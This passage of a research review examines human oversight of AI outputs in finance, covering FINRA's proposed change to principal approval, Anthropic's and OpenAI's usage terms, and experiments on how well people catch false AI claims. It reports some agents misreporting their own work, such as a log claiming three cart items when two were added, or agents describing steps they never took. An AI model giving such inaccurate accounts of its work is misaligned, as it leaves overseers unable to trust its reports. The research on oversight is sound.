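We could judge the proposal more easily if we knew how many errors principals catch today. The notice doesn't include an estimate, but its figures on filings give a partial view. Firms must send certain retail communications to FINRA, whose staff review each one and reply with a letter stating whether it meets the standards. Because a principal has to approve every communication before the firm files it, any fault that FINRA's staff find is one that a principal missed or accepted.

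| Required filings, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| – from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| – containing funds' own performance rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

Ten percent of the 172,898 communications is about 17,300 that principals had approved and investors could already read. "Noncompliant" covers any violation of the rule, including technical ones. FINRA's staff often object to false or misleading language, but also to missing risk warnings and badly presented performance figures, so these percentages are not rates of fabrication.

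They also aren't catch rates, because there is no count of the faulty drafts that principals stopped. Principals would have caught half of all the faulty drafts if they had rejected another 17,300, and 91% if they had rejected 173,000.

Principals at the new firms had approved all 1,295 communications, but FINRA found fault with 889 of them. Some of these firms may have treated FINRA's review as the real check, and many were presumably still learning the rules. Requiring a principal's approval evidently did not make up for that.

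FINRA uses the same records to support a related proposal. Firms currently must file advertisements containing a fund's own rankings or comparisons before first use, and the proposal would let them file within ten business days after it. FINRA acknowledges that investors might act on false information before anyone corrects it, but considers the risk low, partly because 13% of these filings were noncompliant, compared with 24% of all filings made before first use.

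That comparison is misleading because the new firms push up the 24%. Without their filings, the rate is about 6%. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary fund communications that firms already file after use. Of those, 10% were noncompliant, and the advertisements with rankings were noncompliant somewhat more often. The risk may still be small, since firms filed only 1,315 such advertisements in three years, but the 24% figure doesn't show that.

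The records also show how slow human review can be. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review material filed after first use. Since firms have ten business days to file, a faulty advertisement could circulate for about five weeks before the firm got a letter about it. Reviews of material filed before first use took an average of 17 business days, down from 40 in 2023. A delay that long may be tolerable for a fund advertisement, but not for a customer waiting for a reply in a chat window.

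### The comments and the next steps

Supporters of the change mainly point to the volume of communications. The International Council for Derivative Trading's *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* argues that the approval rule dates from a time when firms produced a countable number of communications, and it cites the 172,898 filings as a sign of how much this has changed. But the notice reports a median of only eight filings per firm over the three years in which those filings were made. Firms don't have to file everything they publish, so their total output may be far larger, but the filings can't show that AI has made it unmanageable.

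The council more usefully asks FINRA to confirm that the factor on qualifications applies to the reviewer of record, because the writer and reviewer of AI-generated text are no longer part of the same chain of work. Firms would then know whose experience counts, but this would help only with texts that somebody reviews.

Sean Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, also supports the proposal, although it would end the requirement for approvals like his. He argues that retail communications don't all carry the same risk and that firms should be able to put reviewers where they do the most good. His argument is sound if firms can tell which communications are risky.

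Under the proposal, firms could also no longer meet the requirement simply by getting a principal's approval, as the law firm Holland & Knight points out in an alert on Mondaq. They would have to set up and implement a reasonable system for supervising communications. For a firm with an AI agent, this could be harder than getting approval, because the firm would have to justify its choice of which answers to leave unreviewed.

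The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. The proposal still needs SEC review, and FINRA may revise it before it takes effect. Until a new rule is in force, principals must continue to approve retail communications.

### Anthropic's terms for using Claude

Companies that FINRA does not regulate may still have a contractual duty to use human reviewers. Anthropic sets conditions for individuals and businesses that use its Claude models, including through a cloud provider. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, reports that the current version of these conditions took effect on 12 November 2026.

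Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" what it calls high-risk AI recommendations before anyone delivers them as advice to an individual who might rely on them, or uses them to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, the authority to change it, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer also remains responsible for the output's accuracy. A company that uses AI in this way must tell the individual that it did so.

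Three of the areas on Anthropic's list concern money:

- **Finance:** personalised recommendations to buy, sell, hold or choose among specific investments, advice on a person's own taxes, and the preparation of a tax return.
- **Credit:** approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, reducing or closing an existing one, and producing credit scores for such decisions.
- **Insurance:** underwriting and pricing policies, deciding claims or coverage, and cancelling or declining to renew a policy.

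The exclusions are broad. They cover general information that the model doesn't apply to an individual's circumstances, such as an explanation of how investing works, and internal drafting, research and summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation. They also cover cases where the model applies a fixed rule or formula without exercising judgment about the person. A financial adviser may therefore use an unreviewed summary by Claude to prepare advice. If the summary contains an invented figure, the adviser has to notice it without a separate check.

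A few examples show how differently Rule 2210 and Anthropic's policy select answers for human approval.

| Message | Must a principal approve it first under Rule 2210? | Must a qualified person review it first under Anthropic's policy? |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's agent tells one customer the wrong transfer fee | No | No |
| A broker's agent advises one customer to buy a named fund | No | Yes |
| A broker emails 500 customers an AI-written advertisement for the fund | Yes | Probably not, because it isn't personalised |
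| An insurer's agent rejects a customer's claim | Outside the rule | Yes |
| A shop's agent gives the wrong return period for headphones | Outside the rule | Probably not, because refunds are not a listed area |

For investments, the two sets of requirements nearly complement each other. FINRA requires a person to approve promotion aimed at many people, and Anthropic requires a person to review advice aimed at one. Neither requires anyone to check what an AI agent says about a fee before the customer sees it, and the same is probably true of a return period. Errors in similar kinds of statement caused the trouble at Air Canada and Anysphere.

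#### Use by businesses

Anthropic has changed the scope of its review requirement. An earlier Anthropic policy required businesses that used its tools to give legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review any content before it reached consumers. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then specified that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses.

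The current policy has no such general exemption. It applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, so a bank that uses Claude to refuse a loan needs a qualified reviewer even if the applicant never sees Claude's output. The policy still excludes business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. An analyst who uses Claude to compare companies' revenue for an investment fund would probably need no review, however much money depended on the figures.

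Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes Anthropic as calling the new rules for health and finance a clarification. The rules may be a considerable extension for businesses that relied on the 2025 wording.

#### Favourable decisions

Where the law allows it, companies may skip human review for some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered. For example, if a customer claims $1,000, a qualified person must review the agent's decision if it approves only $800, but not if it approves the full amount.

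This saves reviewers' time and protects people against wrongful refusals. It gives less protection against mistakes in the customer's favour, which can also do harm, as in Moffatt's case. A patient could have an expensive operation after an agent wrongly approved coverage, then have to pay for it if the insurer reversed the decision.

#### How Anthropic checks compliance

Anthropic uses detection and monitoring to enforce its policy and may warn users, limit their access or end it. These methods are better suited to catching requests for malware, which appear in the text users send to Claude, than to checking whether a qualified person reviewed an answer. That review usually takes place after Claude answers, inside the company that uses it, so Anthropic would have difficulty telling whether an adviser studied the draft, glanced at it or sent it on unread.

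Unlike FINRA's rules, the policy also doesn't require a record of who approved a communication and when. Marks & Clerk question how Anthropic's safety teams will enforce the terms and whether contracts are enough without government regulation. A company that complies fully ensures only that a qualified person looked at the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether that person would notice an invented figure.

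### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 contain two similar but more generally worded restrictions. They prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit companies from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including financial activities, credit and insurance.

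"Appropriate involvement" is a looser standard than Anthropic's requirement to review each recommendation before delivery. A licensed adviser who designed the service and graded a sample of its answers might count as involved, even if nobody had read the answer a customer acted on. A statement about a fee or a refund period would usually fall outside both restrictions, since giving it requires no licence and involves no major decision.

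### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The financial uses that the Act classes as high-risk are assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that only answers questions about fees or refunds would not normally be high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so papers from early 2026 that give the August deadline are out of date.

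## Experiments on readers judging single AI answers

Researchers measure how often people notice false claims in AI answers by planting some and counting those that readers identify. The simplest experiments show people one question with one answer and ask how accurate the answer is. Checking an agent's work over several steps is a different task, studied in separate experiments.

### Warning readers that an answer may be wrong

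Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested 419 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers chose 54 general questions on uncontroversial subjects and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write three answers to each: one correct, one subtly false and one grossly false. For example, one correct answer gave a colour as white. The subtly false version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the grossly false version made it neon green and called this a secret of the world's space agencies.

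Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each type, and rated them from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a line warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

The warning lowered the average rating of slightly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and of grossly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Correct answers stayed at about 4, so the warning did not make readers suspicious of everything. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching a false answer, the warning raised the catch rate from 48% to 57% for grossly false answers and from 25% to 32% for slightly false ones, so readers who saw the warning still missed about two thirds of the slightly false answers.

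The researchers set the chance level at 40% because someone clicking at random would choose 1 or 2 that often. This makes the readers look worse at judging answers than they were. They tended to believe what they read, but still rated correct answers well above slightly false ones.

Participants' reasons for calling an answer false help explain why small distortions are hard to catch. About 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% mentioned logical errors and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. A reply that gives a transfer fee as $25 instead of $75 contains no logical error and sounds sensible. A small change in wording can still be costly, as when Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about whether a customer could apply for a bereavement fare after the trip.

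Participants also had no documents to check the answers against, and they averaged about 43 seconds per answer. They were therefore more like customers reading a reply in a chat window than employees reviewing a draft. A warning to customers seems worth including because it costs almost nothing, but it can't be the main protection.

### Giving readers search results

Readers should judge an answer better when they can compare it with other material. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 560 adults in the United States. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, again in three versions, and each participant rated nine of them.

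One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had a search bar with a query already typed in, which they could change, and had to run the search and upload a screenshot of what they found. Everyone rated their confidence in their verdict from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Correct answers | Slightly false | Grossly false |
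|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Accuracy, fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Accuracy, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, no search results | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Confidence, fixed results | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Confidence, own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

Showing people fixed search results and letting them search for themselves lowered their ratings of false answers by similar amounts. The gap between ratings of correct and slightly false answers grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with fixed results and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Only those who did their own searches also rated correct answers higher, which could mean fewer false alarms in a review team.

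Better search results don't explain this difference, since about 91% of the result sets in both groups contained at least one correct answer. The researchers suggest that people may distrust a system that supplies the evidence for its own answer, but they want to see the finding replicated.

Search helped less than one might hope. Slightly false answers still scored about 3.4 on average, above the middle of the scale, even though the results usually included the right answer. The paper reports average ratings, not the share of false answers that people identified.

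Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who did their own searches were more confident about correct answers than the other groups, and their confidence was justified. But participants who said they enjoyed analytical thinking were more confident about all three types of answer, though they were better only at recognising the grossly false ones. So a company shouldn't assume its most confident reviewers catch the most errors.

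Search results also lowered participants' opinion of the language model, from 3.55 to about 3.33 out of 5. Customers who can check an agent's answers may therefore like the agent less, which would give companies a reason not to help them check.

Participants in the third group had to search, but a customer or a busy employee can skip the search, so the experiment shows what checking can achieve when people do it.

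### Following wrong advice

In the warning experiment, participants could like, dislike or share each answer as well as rate it. The warning led them to dislike more of the false answers, but they liked and shared just as many as the group that saw no warning. Across both groups, participants liked 52% of the slightly false answers.

A company could tell its reviewers to release only answers they would rate 4 or 5, but the participants gave lower ratings to 28% of the correct answers. At that rate, if 9,800 of 10,000 answers were correct, reviewers would hold back about 2,700 of the correct ones.

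Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do with wrong advice. Participants solved seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants typed their own answers and could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give a randomly chosen answer, either the correct one or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

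The first study tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly, although they opened it for only about half of the problems. When they opened it and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Shaw and Nave report how often people followed the chatbot. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives something close to a catch rate and a false alarm rate.

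| Study and condition | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 20% | 7% |
| 2: no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| 2: 30 seconds per problem | 28% | 33% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 42% | 8% |

Under time pressure, people rejected correct advice at least as often as wrong advice, so a rejection did not indicate that the advice was wrong. However, the difference from the group without a time limit was not statistically significant, and some of these rejections may be problems where people ran out of time.

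A monetary reward combined with feedback doubled the share of wrong advice that participants rejected, without increasing the share of correct advice they rejected. They still followed 58% of the wrong answers. The same participants got both the money and the feedback, so the study can't show which helped. Most reviewers at a support desk are already paid, but they rarely learn straight away that they have approved a false reply. A company could give them that feedback by planting false replies among the real ones.

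People who rejected wrong advice sometimes still answered wrongly. Across all the studies, people who received wrong advice followed it in 73.2% of cases, replaced it with the correct answer in 19.7%, and replaced it with another wrong answer in 7.1%. A support employee who rewrites a false reply could likewise introduce a new error.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65% to 77% in the first study, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

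These figures may overstate how often a reviewer would approve a false reply. They cover only people who chose to consult the chatbot, who tended to trust AI more and hadn't been asked to check its work. But the task was easier than reviewing a refund in one way, because the problem contained everything needed to refute the wrong answer, and many people evidently still didn't do the sum.

### Medical experts, laypeople and language models

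Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the subject. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 people who had studied medicine or health at university with 30 laypeople. The study used 500 pairs of health questions and answers from a larger collection, also called MedHalu, in which GPT-3.5 had written the false answers. Three people from each group judged each answer. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, an average of 2.4 minutes per answer.

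The researchers also tested the language models LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions came from three sources. Medical experts wrote the HealthQA questions, and consumers submitted the rest.

| Questions | Accuracy: experts | Accuracy: laypeople | Accuracy: GPT-4 | Estimated catch rate: experts | Estimated catch rate: laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 81% | 67% | 57% | 78% | 59% |
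| MedicationQA (drugs) | 73% | 58% | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| LiveQA (longer questions) | 59% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 47% |

The paper doesn't give catch rates for false answers, but its other figures allow an estimate. It reports accuracy and macro-recall, which is the average of the catch rate c and the share t of correct answers that people accept as correct. About 75% of the answers in the HealthQA part of the collection are false. If the sample had the same mix, the experts' results give two equations:

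0.81 = 0.75c + 0.25t

0.84 = (c + t) / 2

The solution is c = 0.78 and t = 0.90, so the experts caught about 78% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of the correct ones. These estimates are rough, and the paper's precision figures don't fit them exactly. The estimates suggest that experts caught 13 to 19 percentage points more of the false answers than laypeople did. They also suggest that the 70% catch rate assumed in the earlier worked example is close to what medical experts achieved with a little over two minutes per answer.

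The experts did much worse on LiveQA. Its questions average 42 words, compared with seven or eight in the other two sets, and often describe the writer's own situation, like messages to a support desk. About 71% of the LiveQA answers in the collection are false, so someone who called every answer false would have beaten the experts' 59% accuracy.

These results warrant caution, partly because about a quarter of the answers in the collection are "input-conflicting", meaning they depart from the question. One such answer, to a question about peroxide drops in a broken eardrum, says only that hydrogen peroxide can damage you, which is unhelpful but not fabricated. The paper also reports almost perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' accuracy on LiveQA.

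Asked how they had recognised false answers, the experts said they had combined their own knowledge with trusted sources such as the NHS website and BMJ Best Practice. They may therefore have done better than the laypeople because they knew more, looked things up or knew where to look.

The language models had no such sources to consult. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the experts' reasoning along with each answer, its accuracy on HealthQA rose from 57% to 81%, but it was no longer checking independently because an expert had already done the work. All three models are also several generations old, so their failure to beat laypeople is weak evidence of what a current live monitor could do.

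Medical evidence can show that qualified people miss many false answers even when they have references, but it can't provide a catch rate for finance. Doctors are trained on facts that are the same for every patient and appear in public reference works. Accounting expertise should help less when an agent invents a shop's return period or misstates a customer's balance, because accountants don't learn those details in training. It may help more when an agent misapplies a tax rule, because the reviewer has to know how the rule works.

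### The evidence from finance

No published experiment seems to measure how often accountants, auditors, financial advisers, compliance staff or support agents find false claims planted in single AI answers. A pilot with financial analysts comes closer, but it accompanies the automatic checker FinGround and is better discussed with that system.

The closest consumer experiment is *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's main regulator of financial firms. Consumers judged lending decisions that an algorithm had helped make. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed.

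People found it harder to spot incorrect data when they saw a list of the data a credit algorithm had used, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by an Australian industry body. The same list helped them challenge flawed logic. Consumers welcomed the extra information and felt more able to disagree with the algorithm, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025). More detail can therefore make people more confident while making incorrect data harder to spot. A company that designs a screen for its reviewers should test separately whether they catch wrong figures and whether they catch misapplied rules.

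In one experiment on how far auditors rely on AI, a client's management proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a present value. A valuation specialist warned the auditors that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Auditors who felt that their own AI skills were inadequate tended to give too little weight to the specialist's good advice when it drew on AI (Gies Business, 2026). Dismissing good advice is the opposite error from accepting a fabrication, but it is also a failure of review because the auditor might let an aggressive valuation stand.

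*How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes two experiments that may provide more direct evidence on auditors. One would test whether using generative AI makes auditors' judgment worse in a later task. The proposal contains no results.

Surveys suggest that finance teams miss some AI errors. According to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said that such errors had reached their board or an external audience. This figure doesn't give a catch rate because it leaves out the errors that employees stopped.

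A better test could ask accountants to review the financial documents used in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026). The paper tests whether language models can find errors in these documents, such as a claim about passenger growth that contradicts a table. The best model tested, GPT-4o, which is now old, had an F1 score of 52% on errors of general knowledge and 38% on errors that required financial reasoning. F1 scores fall when a model misses errors or flags correct text.

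### Whether trained and paid reviewers do better

A company could object that its reviewers, unlike volunteers from a website, know the subject, are paid to find errors, and can open the policy and the customer's record. The experiments support parts of this objection, but none tests all of it.

The evidence that expertise helps comes mainly from MedHalu, but the experts there used reference works, so it is hard to say how much their own knowledge contributed. Evidence from education is less reassuring. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong score. They labelled the score as coming from either an AI system or a person.

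Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade when they believed it came from AI. The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, according to Silicon Canals. In one example, a student had four of five parts right and deserved eight points, but the score shown was five. The teachers could see all the information they needed to find the error. Checking a grade against its parts is similar to checking a refund against an order, so professional experience and complete evidence may not be enough for reviewers to catch refund errors either.

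Professionals can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Contextual information that the AI lacked did improve their performance. The radiologists were making diagnoses, not looking for fabricated claims, but the result suggests that experts still need the facts of the case.

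The search experiment gives the cleanest evidence that access to sources helps readers judge answers. Its researchers randomly assigned people to groups, so the groups should have differed only in the search results they had. With those results, the gap between ordinary readers' ratings of correct and slightly false answers was about twice as large. No experiment isolates the effect of expertise in the same way.

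Access to the source therefore probably matters more than expertise for most claims about fees, refund periods and balances. A new employee can check a fee by comparing it with the fee schedule, but even an experienced employee who can't see the schedule has to guess or remember. However, the teachers and Shaw and Nave's participants had the evidence and often didn't use it. A company may need to make reviewers mark the passage that supports each claim, so that they can't approve a reply without looking at the source.

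A better experiment would test experienced and new support staff, giving half of each group the policy and the customer's record. All of them would review the same replies, a few of which would contain false claims. These would need to be rare. In the warning, search, problem-solving and medical experiments, half to three quarters of the answers or advice were false. A reviewer who sees only one false claim in every 50 replies has much less reason to stay alert, and may catch a smaller share of them than these experiments suggest.

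## Experiments on people checking an agent's work

An AI agent can give its reviewer a trace as well as an answer. The trace records the agent's plan, describes each action and often includes screenshots of the web pages the agent opened. A reviewer who sees only "You would save $140" has to redo the task to check it, but one who also has the trace can look for mistakes in the agent's steps.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang that supports showing people an agent's steps. People who saw only the visible output of a coding agent never got a task fully right with it, because many different faults in a program can produce the same output. However, a trace of those steps takes time to read, and the model that did the work usually writes it.

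### A family's aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people check an agent's traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

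In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts.

The calculation itself is simple:

saving = 4 × (2a + y + t) − P

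The variables a, y and t are the day prices for an adult, the older child and the toddler, and P is the total price of the passes. In a made-up example, an adult pays $40, the older child $30 and the toddler nothing, and the passes cost $300. The family saves 4 × $110 − $300 = $140. If the agent wrongly puts the older child's ticket at $20, it reports a saving of only $100. A reviewer who only redoes the arithmetic will miss the error, because the arithmetic is still correct.

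The most common error was of this kind. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The aquarium's adult price was also uncertain because it varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. In the made-up example, a $10 difference in the adult price changes the saving by $80.

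The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent then failed to get the resident prices they wanted.

Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. An agent's log can also contain fabricated claims. In a food-ordering task, the agent claimed in its log to have put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

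### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged answers that the agent had already produced.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
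| Citation | A written justification, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People made the most errors with the flowchart, which focused on the agent's process. They did best with the specification, which focused on whether the answer met the request. But each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, which may have helped them as much as the specification itself did.

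### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist and the assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. A tick, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met a requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and two answers in each set were wrong. One wrong answer named the wrong Fidelity investment fund, and another gave the saving from museum passes as $195 instead of $265.

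| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the sign shows the direction of the difference. For example, when people missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new interface. Dividing this by the combined standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, and a correction for small samples reduces it to a g of 0.85.

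The new interface slightly improved participants' accuracy but didn't help them catch more errors. They made 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The paper's averages and standard deviations imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) in both cases. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

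With a sample of 12, chance could have strongly affected the results. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made people moderately worse or much better at judging answers. The interval for the time taken to find an error includes zero, and the interval for misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes it. These last two intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if several judgments by the same person came from different people.

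The catch rate is equally uncertain. If the 24 judgments are treated as independent, 13 catches are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. Studies this small are more useful for showing how people make mistakes than for estimating how often they make them.

Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so a busy reviewer might catch fewer errors.

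### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that shows where checking fails. The researchers asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Each person received two correct programs, two with silent defects and two with visible failures. The programs with silent defects passed the automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. Those with visible failures did not pass the tests, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

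Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks. In a billing task, the program ignored refunds, so a customer charged $50 and then refunded $50 would still appear to owe $50. Nine of 12 participants fixed this. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

Most participants who missed a defect had checked something. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but in 23 of those they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the program in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

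If a reviewer only has to hold back a false reply, not fix it, participants caught at least 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%. In five cases, they had evidence of the error in front of them and didn't recognise it.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting which defects they had missed. When they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases, and their average confidence was only slightly lower than when they succeeded. A company that sends answers for a second review only when the first reviewer feels unsure would therefore miss most of these errors. Time spent was a better predictor, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

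Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the increase, but the result fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more wrong advice when they received feedback and a reward.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for support desks, where false replies may be far apart.

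All the tasks were programming tasks, so applying these results to financial claims is an inference. A programmer can test code by running it with new inputs, but a reviewer of a refund reply has to compare it with the policy and the order. The knowledge needed also differs. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small. The difference between making a check and making one that could reveal the error probably does carry over.

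### How a reasonable process hides a wrong result

In the Microsoft study of the three summaries, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Some participants did catch errors by noticing a bad process, which is a good reason to doubt an answer. But a good plan doesn't show that the agent carried out every step correctly. For example, an agent can sensibly plan to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes, but still guess the youth price.

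Participants in the final study often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Confirming that part of the work was right gave them another reason to trust the rest.

Professionals report similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct and skimmed much of the rest. Most never followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. Yet the developers also described agents that had not done what they said they did.

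In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as credit card payments. People who took part in planning and execution could correct some of the agent's mistakes, but taking part didn't make their trust match whether the result was right. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled participants.

Some people may not judge a model's reasoning separately from its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed.

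*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how seeing a model's reasoning affects whether people accept its answers, using participants who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Groups of 25 people judged answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics questions. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers but were no better at rejecting wrong ones, again accepting 54%. The paper says that reasoning traces make people accept more answers, right or wrong, but its figures show an increase only for right answers.

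### Why keep a human reviewer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nevertheless expect human review to remain important as models improve, because the right answer often depends on preferences and facts that people haven't stated, and because people change their minds as they see results. For example, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when checking prices at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but assumed the opposite at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. Someone would still have to tell a more capable model where the family lived.

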